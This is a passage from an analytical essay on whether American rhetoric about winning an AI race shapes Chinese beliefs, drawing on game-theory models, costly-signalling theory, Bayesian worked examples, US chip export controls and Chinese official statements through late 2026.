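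Despite the report's title, Abraham and her co-authors don't find that the United States and China must be in a prisoner's dilemma. They leave the quantities as symbols, but some example values show how beliefs can change the outcome. Let *A* be 10, *B* be 2, *x* be a quarter and *c* be 3. Accelerating against a cautious rival adds 2 to the expected prize, which is less than the cost of 3, and going slowly is the better choice as long as the chance that the rival accelerates is below one third. Suppose instead that both governments come to believe that winning is worth 16. Accelerating then adds 3.5, which is more than the cost, and is the better choice however likely the rival is to accelerate. If both governments believe firmly enough in a decisive advantage, each can have reason to accelerate even if it trusts the other to go slowly.

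RAND also considered a race that lasts many rounds, in which AGI might arrive in any round and ordinary AI earns money until it does. Even if the prize outweighs the danger, the countries can keep to a slow pace if it earns them more in the meantime and AGI seems far enough away. American claims that AGI is close would make that pace harder to sustain if Chinese leaders believed them. Each country can also threaten to speed up if the other cheats, but it has to be able to detect the cheating, which is difficult because AI is hard to count.

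In a preprint from May 2026, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a country would gain by pausing its work on superintelligence. They allow one country to be ahead of the other and make it uncertain whether anyone can succeed. They also assume that a country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe that ruins both, while one that wins after pausing has none. The result is four possible "worlds":

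- In Safe Harmony, both countries fear a catastrophe so much that they pause.
- In Trust, each would pause if it were confident that the other would, and would race if it were not.
- In Subversion, the country in front pauses and the one behind races to overtake it.
- In Preemption, both race, because they fear a catastrophe less than they fear the other's victory.

Speeches about a country's intentions matter most in Trust, the stag hunt. Beliefs about the prize help determine whether countries are in Trust at all. With two equally capable countries, a prize that goes entirely to the winner, and the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty that Roussel and his co-authors plot, their formulas put the border between Preemption and Trust where a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If the loser still gets 30% of the value of winning, the border falls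 to about 0.8. Two governments that rated a catastrophe at 1.2 would have to race if they believed the winner took everything, but could agree to pause if they believed the loser would get that 30%.

The incentive for preemption is strongest when the two countries are evenly matched. This is a concern because Chinese models have nearly caught up with American ones on some measures.

Roussel and his co-authors think that fear of losing control of AI is growing and that a pause is becoming more realistic. Their evidence is mostly Western and includes a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, polls of Americans, and Biden's executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office. They also cite the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI risks that China signed, but its signature is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders fear. Two of the paper's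 authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the open letter and later called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

Neither model can show that American rhetoric affects China. The RAND researchers give both countries the same information and the same view of the risks, so neither could learn anything from a speech. Roussel and his co-authors assume both sides know how damaging a catastrophe would be. Both teams say that differing beliefs could change the results. The models do show that a belief about the rival, or about the prize, can be enough to start a race that neither side would otherwise have chosen.

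### A prophecy that comes true

*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), by the sociologist Robert Merton, describes how a false belief can become true because people act on it. In his best-known example, depositors hear a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail, and the bank fails because they all withdraw their money. Merton added that the people who spread the rumour will then point to the failure as proof that they were right.

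Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at Cambridge, thinks American talk of an AI race could work in the same way. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) already discussed this rhetoric, but also said that it reflected real changes, such as the ambitious goals China had announced. He has since concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall et al.).

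A race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, as a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) points out. Ó hÉigeartaigh sees many such competitors, but all in the United States. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, he contrasts Beijing's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. Transformer reports that he calls the story of a US-China race a "dangerous fiction" because China might respond to it by starting one.

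The American belief that Beijing was pursuing AGI is a self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's sense only if it was false to begin with and Americans acted on it. The evidence that it was false is fairly good, though a shortage of chips may explain part of Beijing's apparent lack of interest in AGI. Some Americans did act on it. The Biden officials who tried to keep advanced chips from China were partly worried about AGI, but they also had ordinary military reasons and might have restricted the chips anyway.

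The last requirement is that China changes course because of what Americans say and do, and the evidence for this is thin. Samm Sacks was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference in July 2025 when the White House released its Action Plan. At one meeting, according to Transformer, a Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line about "global dominance" made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one remark by an unnamed person, but it suggests that American rhetoric could change China's course without frightening Xi Jinping, by weakening the people in Beijing who want to slow down.

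Werner (2024) writes in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* that American AI companies aim their warnings about China at Washington, but Beijing is listening too. If Chinese leaders came to believe that falling behind meant permanent subjugation, they would have reason to do whatever it took to catch up, or to stop everyone's progress by disrupting the supply of chips. Each Chinese effort to catch up would then give the Americans another reason to accelerate. Werner points to China's limits on exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and to a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry.

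These are real responses, but mostly to American export controls. China could have restricted gallium in retaliation for the controls even without any American talk of dominance. The chip fund was also the third of its kind in ten years, so it continued a policy older than the fear of AGI. Rhodium Group's *The real stakes of the AI race* describes a similar "snowball effect", in which a cornered China looks for leverage over the United States in places such as the Taiwan Strait. In that account, too, the effect starts with technology controls. A government under such controls can conclude from the controls alone that Washington wants it to fall behind. The speeches may still affect how it interprets them, since a limit on chip sales looks more threatening if the officials behind it say they are racing for a decisive advantage.

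The October 2026 paper by Rendall and his co-authors is the most complete statement of the case against racing. They argue that a race would expose the United States to three dangers: losing, provoking a war, and building a superintelligence nobody can control. Two of them, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, had already judged in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that no race to AGI was under way, and the new paper broadly keeps to that view. It notes the absence of the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons, and cites Washington's decision to let Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions as a sign that the United States hasn't consistently behaved like a country in a race.

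The prophecy has therefore not come true so far, though it still might. Rendall and his co-authors say that China "may feel compelled" to race if the American story takes hold. They cite Werner's essay, which is a sensible argument about what Chinese leaders might think but contains no evidence of what they do think. They also say that an AI race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war. This is plausible, but they don't explain how talk about AI would affect a dispute that is mainly about sovereignty.

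### Fear and incompatible aims in the Taiwan Strait

A simpler explanation for the danger over Taiwan is that the parties understand each other but have conflicting aims. Beijing wants to rule the island, very few people there want unification, and Washington sells them arms. If this explanation is right, the dispute would not change even if an American president stopped talking about AI. Jervis's argument applies best to states that would be content with what they have if they felt safe, and a government that intends to absorb its neighbour is not obviously one of them.

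The political scientist Thomas Christensen accepted that the aims conflict but thought that fear mattered too. He made this argument in *China, the U.S.-Japan Alliance, and the Security Dilemma in East Asia* (1999) and *The Contemporary Security Dilemma* (2002), before he helped run China policy at the State Department. Beijing would like unification, but it most fears losing Taiwan for good and threatens force largely to prevent that. Taipei and Washington most fear an attack. All three can tolerate the present arrangement, in which Taiwan governs itself without declaring independence, though none considers it ideal.

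Each side's precautions against its own worst outcome can look like steps towards the other's. American weapons make an invasion of Taiwan harder, but they would also protect the island if it declared independence. Chinese missiles may be meant to deter such a declaration, but they could just as well support an invasion.

Christensen's argument also contradicts Jervis's view that a purely defensive weapon should reassure a rival. A missile defence for Taiwan can't attack anyone, yet it could alarm Beijing more than some offensive weapons would, because it weakens the threat that Beijing relies on to prevent the island's independence. Christensen therefore thought that Washington had to combine its threats with assurances that it would not use China's restraint to help separate Taiwan permanently.

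This answers the objection only in part. Beijing may tolerate the present arrangement because it isn't yet strong enough to end it, and Xi's goal for 2049 suggests it won't wait indefinitely. The conflict of aims explains the dispute, but fear may help explain when a government that has waited for decades decides it can't wait any longer.

American officials told Reuters that Beijing wanted to see the result of Taiwan's 2028 election, which offers some support for this. A leadership that was only waiting for enough ships would care less about who won. But Beijing could also be acting on hope rather than fear, waiting for a friendlier government that would give it what it wants more easily.

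Christensen wrote about arms sales, missile defences and declarations of independence, not AI. His argument could apply to AI if Chinese leaders came to think that an American lead would make their threats of force useless. Like a missile defence in Taiwan, a data centre in Texas might then worry them because it would let the island stay separate for ever. But "whoever wins AI wins" is about AI in general, so Chinese leaders would have to make the connection to Taiwan themselves.

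## When words change a rival's beliefs and when they are discounted

Most of what Americans say about winning in AI is what political scientists call *cheap talk*, meaning the speaker loses nothing by saying it, whether or not it is true. A government that only wants votes can promise dominance as easily as one that intends to achieve it, so a rival learns little from the promise. A *costly signal* is a statement or act that would harm a government that did not mean it.

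Brandon Yoder points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (2026) that a signal can be credible without hurting an honest sender, as long as it would hurt a dishonest one. An honest company loses little by inviting an auditor to read its accounts, but a fraudulent one could lose everything. A rival learns almost nothing from even a very large sacrifice if a government with quite different plans would have made it too.

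### Tying hands and sinking costs

James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) describes two ways leaders can make their intentions believable. They can *tie their hands* by ensuring that backing down later would hurt them. For example, a president who promises on television to defend an ally will look weak to voters if he then abandons it. Or they can *sink costs* by spending money they won't get back whatever happens next, such as on mobilising troops.

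In Fearon's models leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, because it makes no sense to make a costly threat and then back down when a rival tests it. Leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, but they also run a greater risk of war. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005), Branislav Slantchev objected that mobilisation both sinks costs and ties hands. A country spends the money whether or not it fights, and mobilising also makes it more likely to win, which makes fighting more attractive. Some leaders do bluff in his model, so even a costly signal suggests that a leader will fight without proving it.

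Kai Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) added two more kinds of cost. A government can commit itself to *instalments*, such as the upkeep of a foreign base. It can also incur *reducible costs* now, which it recovers only if it carries out its threat. Quek tested all four kinds on 1,707 American adults, who read about an invented country threatening war over a piece of territory and judged how likely it was to follow through. The country's signal cost 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Reducible costs made the threat more believable even at 2, but the other three kinds did so only at 10. Americans answering an online survey are a poor proxy for the Politburo, but the result is a reason to doubt that token spending makes a threat more convincing.

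### What the statements would cost an insincere government

Fearon wrote about threats and commitments, and most dominance rhetoric is neither. Trump did not tell Beijing that the United States would act if China took a particular step, so he has no threat to back down from.

A president who promises that America will lead the world in AI risks some embarrassment if it falls behind. But nobody agrees on how to measure the lead, so he could probably keep claiming it for years. The claim that the winner will gain a decisive advantage is a prediction, and politicians rarely suffer politically for wrong predictions about technology. Executives who make the same claim may even profit from it, since it helps them raise money.

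The commissioners who called for a Manhattan Project risked very little by doing so, because they only advise Congress. Trump's Genesis Mission came with money, but a government with no interest in AGI might well pay for scientists' computing too.

Only the promise to hold China back requires the United States to accept losses. Export controls cost American companies sales and invite retaliation, and a government that didn't care whether China caught up would have little reason to put up with either.

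### Words that bring trouble on the speaker

Cheap talk can still carry information if a false statement would get the speaker into trouble. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010), Robert Trager gives the example of a job applicant who claims to be an experienced pilot. Making the claim takes no effort, but an applicant who has never flown would be foolish to make it, because the employer might ask them to fly.

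His historical case is from 1876, when Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied, privately and delicately, that it could not guarantee its neutrality. Germany had spent nothing and made no public promise, yet from then on Russia expected it to support Austria. The reply was believable because it risked Germany's friendship with Russia, which Germany would not have done if it cared little about Austria.

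American boasts about AI could in principle work the same way, since they may provoke China into speeding up its AI development or retaliating. But a boast is informative in Trager's sense only if the speaker has weighed that danger and spoken anyway. A president answering a reporter, or a chief executive asking Congress for money, is probably not thinking about Beijing.

Trager's model also shows why a determined state that expects a conflict may keep quiet, since announcing its resolve would give the other side time to prepare. A United States close to a decisive advantage would have a similar reason to say nothing, because an announcement might provoke sabotage or an attack while its rivals could still act. A Chinese analyst could therefore treat confident public statements from the United States as a sign that no breakthrough is near.

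### A worked example

Suppose Beijing puts the chance that an American breakthrough is near at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability, Beijing would multiply these odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the new evidence if a breakthrough is near divided by its probability if one is not. All numbers here are invented.

Suppose Beijing sees a 10% chance that an American breakthrough is near, and an American official then boasts that the United States is about to win. If officials would say this 55% of the time with a breakthrough near and 50% of the time without one, the boast is 1.1 times as likely when a breakthrough is near. The odds rise from 1:9 to 1.1:9, which raises Beijing's estimate from 10% to about 11%.

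Suppose Washington takes chips away from paying customers to train a single government system. If this is five times as likely when a breakthrough is near as when it is not, the odds become 5 to 9 and the estimate rises from 10% to about 36%. An analyst who thinks governments with a real lead stay quiet might give the boast a ratio of 0.8, which would lower the original 10% estimate to about 8%.

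How strongly a statement counts as evidence depends on the question. A boast may be hardly any evidence about whether a breakthrough is near, but much better evidence that American politicians want to beat China. Beijing could learn a good deal from speeches about American ambitions and nothing about the state of the technology.

### What leaders notice and what intelligence services count

Real governments don't weigh evidence this neatly. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo examined more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study how governments judge a rival's long-term intentions. Her three cases were British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American views of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term.

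She compared three explanations. The first is that governments look at actions that carry risks or burdens for the rival, such as invasions and treaties, and the second is that they look at the size of its forces. The third, her own, is that leaders and intelligence services pay attention to different things, and it fitted the cases best. Leaders relied heavily on vivid information, above all their impressions from meeting the other side's leaders, including tone of voice and mood, while intelligence services mostly counted weapons.

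Both methods could lead to serious misjudgments. Neville Chamberlain and his colleagues drew on Hitler's private assurances to judge what he wanted. The British Chiefs of Staff counted German forces and estimated in April 1938 that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. American estimates of Soviet power were sometimes circular because analysts projected future Soviet forces from assumptions about Soviet intentions, then inferred Soviet intentions from those projections.

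If Yarhi-Milo's findings apply to China, its intelligence services will pay more attention to chips, power supplies and data centres than to speeches, while Xi may care more about how Trump behaves when they meet. The phrase "Manhattan Project" is also much easier to picture than a table of chip exports, but Yarhi-Milo's evidence is mainly about personal encounters and doesn't show that slogans have the same effect.

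Xi's personal impressions could matter more because fewer people may be able to tell him that he has misread an American president. He has concentrated authority in himself and removed most of his top generals, whereas Carter heard his national security adviser and his secretary of state disagree about Soviet intentions. This is an inference, since nobody outside Xi's circle can check how he judges a rival's intentions. Yarhi-Milo studied only Western democracies because the records of other governments aren't good enough to show how their leaders reached such judgements.

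### Chip controls since 2022

Those in Beijing who judge American speeches can compare them with four years of American policy. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, restricted sales of advanced chips and supercomputer parts to China. On 17 October 2023 it extended the rules to less capable chips and more kinds of chipmaking equipment. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes the stated purpose as countering China's military modernisation.

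The 2023 rule also covered chips exported to other countries "for an entity" based in China, but it did not specify whether this included renting out their computing power. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips began renting time on them in Malaysia, Singapore and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a much broader rule that would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the broader rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).

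BIS moved to restrict the rentals on 16 November 2026, with a rule that took effect three days later. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at the power of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Companies already renting out more than that have 90 days to get a licence, and the rule also covers data centres that train models for Chinese customers (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

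It is unclear how much the rule costs the United States. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that it could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it would not affect total revenue because other customers were waiting for the chips. If Jefferies is right, Washington has accepted a large loss of American revenue to keep computing power from China. The loss would be much smaller than it looks if Kress is right, though the rule could still do China a lot of harm.

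BIS's announcement said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. The law firm WilmerHale, in its briefing *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), interprets this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule. Beijing could conclude that the White House was determined enough to overrule a reluctant department, or that the policy might not outlast the officials who pushed for it.

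US export controls are strong evidence that Washington wants to limit China's computing power, but much weaker evidence that it expects a decisive advantage from AI soon, because a government worried only about ordinary weapons would also have reason to impose most of them.

### The data-centre build-out

American companies are also buying huge numbers of chips. Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*, reports that Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter ending 25 October 2026, up 110% from a year earlier. That total includes customers worldwide, but American technology companies are among the largest.

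Spending on this scale supports the claim that Americans are serious, but the companies would also build data centres if they expected AI to be very profitable without reaching AGI. Quek's reducible costs are convincing because a government recovers the money only by following through, whereas a data centre earns rent whether or not anyone reaches AGI. The investors' spending is also not direct evidence of what the president intends.

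The distinction may not matter much to an intelligence service that judges intentions by counting. The same buildings could serve a crash programme if Washington ever ordered one, and an analyst in Beijing watching them go up could reasonably worry about how quickly that might happen.

### The chips Washington agreed to sell

A government that believed it was about to win a decisive advantage would be unlikely to let its rival buy the means to catch up. Yet the Trump administration agreed in 2025 to let Nvidia sell China the H20, a chip the company had weakened to stay within earlier export limits. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, agreed to give the US government 15% of Nvidia's revenue from AI chips in China.

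In December 2025, after meeting Xi, Trump said he would allow sales of the considerably stronger H200. BIS published the terms on 15 January 2026. It would consider applications case by case instead of refusing them by default, and it capped shipments to China at half the number shipped to American customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists further conditions, including tests in the United States and a 25% tariff on chips passing through the country on their way to China. The government approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

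Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. This was about 2% of its revenue. Several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s. Roughly 600,000 more were still in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wants its companies to use Chinese processors, had not approved large-scale imports. Together those chips had about 800 times the computing power at which the remote-access rule requires a licence.

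Nvidia told investors on 17 November that it had stopped shipping the licensed chips, but it gave no reason. Huang had resigned the week before over a relationship with a woman whom American authorities have linked to Chinese intelligence, and the company may have wanted to look careful. Washington's offer is better evidence of American intentions than the deliveries are, because Washington was willing to let a rival have many good chips and Beijing turned most of them away.

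Washington offered to allow sales of the H200, which is two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips, the Rubin family, but refused to allow sales of the generation in between. Some supporters of the sales also wanted to keep China dependent on American technology, which officials would have little reason to do if they expected to win outright within a few years.

In the worked example, if an offer were half as likely when a breakthrough is near as when one is not, it would cut Beijing's estimate of the chance that a breakthrough is near from 10% to about 5%. If a costly act had already raised that estimate to 36%, the offer would lower it to about 22%.

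### When cheap talk adds up

A single boast may be weak evidence, but Beijing hears hundreds. Ten boasts, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, would raise an estimate of 10% to about 22%, but only if each speaker has independent reasons for thinking that a breakthrough is near. Ten people repeating one talking point add little more evidence than one person, and many of the Americans who warn about the race have read the same reports, hired the same lobbyists or wanted the same contracts.

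In *Decoding Intentions*, a study of AI signals for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) argue that compatible statements from public and private leaders make a commitment more credible. They also warn that officials who don't know enough about the technology may misread signals. American leaders agree that the United States should win the AI race, but they disagree about how close AGI is and whether China should have American chips, so Beijing hears conflicting statements on those questions.

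Existing suspicion can also make a boast more persuasive than it should be. By Bayes' rule, a Chinese official who already puts the chance of an American breakthrough at 40% should move only to about 42% after a boast with a likelihood ratio of 1.1. Yarhi-Milo found that suspicious people often don't reason this way. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, kept believing that the Soviet Union was expansionist even after Mikhail Gorbachev took costly steps to show otherwise. A Chinese official who thought like Weinberger might take each boast as an admission and the offer of H200s as a trick. If he gave the boast a ratio of 2 and ignored the offer, he would go from 40% to 57%. But such an official could probably find grounds for alarm in the chip controls alone, so quieter American speeches might not calm him much.

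Words probably matter most when they explain a costly act. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 30% chance that the chip controls are meant to keep China's whole economy behind, and a 70% chance that they are aimed only at its military. The controls might look much the same in either case, but a remark by an official who helped write them could help Beijing tell which aim is more likely. If the remark were three times as likely under the broader aim, the probability Beijing assigns to that aim would rise from 30% to 56%, even though the official gave up nothing by making it.

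A statement about the purpose of the controls can change Beijing's beliefs only if the speaker knows why the government acted. A senator or chip executive who says the controls are meant to hold back the Chinese economy is mostly guessing. If an official said it, the admission would also be credible for the reason Trager gives, since officials have some reason to avoid a statement that would embarrass allies and invite retaliation. BIS has published narrower reasons, citing military modernisation in 2022 and the need to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions in 2026.

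## How Beijing has answered

Chinese officials don't accept BIS's reasons. On 17 November 2026, the day after BIS announced its rule on rented computing power, a journalist asked the Foreign Ministry about it. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused the United States of overstretching the idea of national security and "unjustifiably suppressing" China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). BIS had presented the rule as a way to control access to "American super intelligence technology", but Guo talked about companies and supply chains.

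His complaint matches one of three conclusions that Chinese leaders might draw from American words and acts:

- Containment: Washington wants to slow China's technological development.
- Monopoly: the United States wants its own companies to control the AI industry, so that everyone else has to buy from them on American terms.
- Decisive advantage: the United States will soon have a lead in AI that China can never reverse.

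Chinese leaders would think their time to act was running out only if they believed the United States was likely to gain a decisive advantage soon. Believing that the Americans want such an advantage would not be enough. A country that thinks its rival is containing it, or building a monopoly, can work on its own chips for twenty years and expect to be better off at the end. If it thinks the rival will soon be out of reach, it will expect little benefit from those twenty years of work.

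### Xi and the Politburo

Xi's words carry the most authority because Chinese officials treat them as instructions. They are weaker evidence of what he fears, since his staff write them for an audience and state media publish only what the party wants people to read.

In April 2025 the Politburo, the two dozen or so officials at the top of the Communist Party, held its first study session on AI since 2018. Xi Jinping told the members that China needed breakthroughs in basic research if it was to "seize this critical moment and win superiority in the field of AI", according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). He also told officials to concentrate on mastering advanced chips and software.

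The phrase about superiority, like the first line of Trump's Action Plan, is more alarming than the text that follows it. Xi wanted AI in traditional industries, schools and laboratories, and warned that it brought "unprecedented risks". The summary doesn't mention AGI, superintelligence or the United States.

Eight specialists commented on the session in Webster and Loke's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, a forum on a Stanford website. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society gave the most worrying interpretation, writing that Chinese leaders increasingly sensed that the United States meant to race to AGI, gain a decisive strategic advantage over China and use it. He thought Xi was calling for Chinese-made chips in response to what the leadership "likely sees as an existential threat" from falling behind.

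Triolo's comment is the clearest support for the idea that American talk of AGI has frightened Beijing. But he cited no source when he made it, and he was describing what Chinese leaders think the Americans want, not whether they expect the Americans to succeed within a few years.

Helen Toner of Georgetown was struck by how little the party's message had changed. Xinhua's summary mentioned neither large language models nor AGI, and the professor who lectured the Politburo came from an older branch of machine learning. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, thought China expected to win by using AI more widely. Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute added that officials would probably support AGI too if it were useful and reasonably safe, so their silence doesn't mean they have rejected it.

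Triolo and Toner could both be right if the leaders discussed American plans in private and Xinhua left that discussion out. But leaders who thought the US was close to AGI would probably have wanted to hear from someone who builds large language models. Anyone can also check Toner's evidence, which is in the published text.

In July 2026 Xi attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time. Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, took this as a sign that Beijing was turning AI into a pillar of its geopolitical strategy. Xi (2026) said in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He also urged countries to oppose "placing one country's security over that of others", which sounds like a complaint about containment.

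Xi compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet. All three eventually spread around the world, so the comparison doesn't suggest that one country will dominate AI permanently. But he was speaking to foreign delegations, many from poorer countries that China is courting, and he could have given much the same speech even if he privately feared an American breakthrough.

Xi sounded just as calm in November, when China hosted the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Two days after BIS announced its chip rule, he told business leaders that protectionism was "rampant" and asked whether countries should "open doors or close doors" (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit*, 2026). Gulf News reported that he also called for closer cooperation on AI (*Chinese President calls for stronger AI cooperation at APEC CEO Summit 2026*,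 2026). Trump attended the leaders' meeting the next day (*High stakes in the tech capital*, 2026). As host, Xi had good reason to be polite whatever he thought of the rule.

### The ministries

Ministry spokespeople give approved answers, usually to journalists' questions. The answers show what the government wants on the record, and sometimes include warnings of what it will do next. They don't show what Xi believes, and a spokesperson may say nothing about a subject only because nobody asked.

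On 5 June 2026 a journalist asked Mao Ning, another Foreign Ministry spokesperson, about the global AI race. She replied that AI should not be "owned by major countries, still less dominated by contest and rivalry", according to Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries* (2026). Mao was objecting to the idea of a race, and did not claim that China was winning or warn that it must not lose. Anadolu (2026) noted that DeepSeek was the top "trending" software supplier that month among the American businesses in one spending survey. China therefore had commercial reasons to prefer an open market to a contest between two blocs.

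In September, China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry", the Los Angeles Times reports. The ministry was responding to the FBI and two other American security agencies, which had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models by *distillation*, or training one model on another's answers. It said many AI companies did this. The ministry was defending Chinese companies against a charge of copying, so accusing the United States of unfair competition was an obvious reply. Cheaper competitors can also break a monopoly, and Chinese companies were already trying to do so.

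Later that month Trump and Xi met in the United States, where American officials had begun saying "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". On 26 September the Foreign Ministry said that China "respects the U.S. formulation", according to *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), though its spokesperson kept using "artificial intelligence".

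The ministry probably understood "super intelligence" as a new name for the same technology, which is what the term often means in Washington. If Chinese diplomats had taken it literally, they would hardly have treated it as a question of wording. They may also have wanted to humour Trump, which required no concession from them.

Officials responded much more sharply to the chip rule in November. The Commerce Ministry asked for talks but threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said that export controls upset Beijing more than almost anything "other than maybe Taiwan" (The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit*, 2026).

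Beijing had criticized Amodei's essay, but it responded to the rule with a threat. This is what one would expect from a government that pays more attention to consequential actions than to talk, although an essay is also harder to retaliate against than a rule.

Chinese statements are harder to match to the big American programmes. The Commission's call for an AGI Manhattan Project in 2024 seems to have drawn little official comment in China, though a reply could easily have gone unnoticed abroad. In July 2025, the month the White House released its Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang presented a Chinese plan for governing AI at the World AI Conference. According to The Wire China, it called for "global solidarity" and common technical standards. The contrast with "global dominance" suited Beijing well, but Chinese officials must have begun work on their plan before they saw the American one. The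 complaint that Samm Sacks heard at the same conference is more direct evidence of how Trump's plan was received there.

How Beijing interpreted the Genesis Mission is even less clear. Seven months earlier, Xi had told the Politburo to use AI to "lead a paradigm shift in scientific research", which is close to the mission's goal. Chinese officials could therefore have recognised the mission as a science programme, despite the reference to the Manhattan Project.

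### Newspapers, scholars and commentators

State newspapers are further from the leadership than the ministries are, but their editorials show which arguments the party wants readers to hear, or at least allows. The Global Times, a tabloid under the People's Daily, the party's main newspaper, is often harsher than China's diplomats.

On 13 September 2026, an editorial in Chinese official media called an essay by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a "Cold War playbook". According to ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU.* (2026), the editorial argued that Amodei wanted to "strangle" China's AI development and widen the gap before negotiating a slowdown with Beijing. The editors objected to his proposals to ban sales of powerful chips and chipmaking machines, crack down on distillation, and guard American models against theft. NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As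 "Cold War Playbook"* reports their conclusion that Washington wanted to curb Chinese AI and preserve its "monopolistic hegemony".

The editors had some grounds for suspicion. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei had also asked Washington to crack down on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. BIS did so two months later. But the editors were accusing Amodei of wanting the United States to widen its lead so that it could negotiate from a stronger position. That is well short of saying that the United States was about to win for good, because China would still have something to negotiate about.

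Three days later, the same newspaper published *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), in which Chinese experts commented on the American debate. Ma Jihua, a telecoms specialist, thought American companies were nervous because Chinese models were improving so fast. He expected no company to slow down, because each wanted only the others to do so. Li Yong, of a Chinese trade association, called the warnings about runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments hadn't given them an overwhelming lead. Qi cited a Stanford report that put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%.

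Anyone who believes this thinks time is on China's side, and so has little reason to hurry. But a state newspaper would be very unlikely to publish an expert who thought China was about to lose permanently, so some people in Beijing may hold that view despite Qi's article.

Scholars have more freedom than spokespeople, and some advise the government, but they publish under the same censorship. Chen Hong of East China Normal University said that BIS had rushed out the November rule because of political pressure and "departmental power struggles" (Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*). WilmerHale also saw signs of division within the US government.

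Some Chinese writers, like American critics of the AI race, blame the rhetoric on companies that stand to gain from it. Zhang Monan, of a Beijing research institute, describes a "tech-political complex" of Silicon Valley's right wing and the Trump administration that is pushing for technological blockades against China, according to a summary on China-US Focus. *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?*, ChinAI's translation of a piece by the editors of the journal Beijing Cultural Review, contrasts America's runaway "tech capital" with DeepSeek's open-source approach. Readers who accept this explanation will probably discount much of what American executives say about AGI.

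Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote in The Wire China, after the Action Plan came out, that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was close. These advisers saw current methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. AI has improved a great deal since then, and some of them may have changed their minds.

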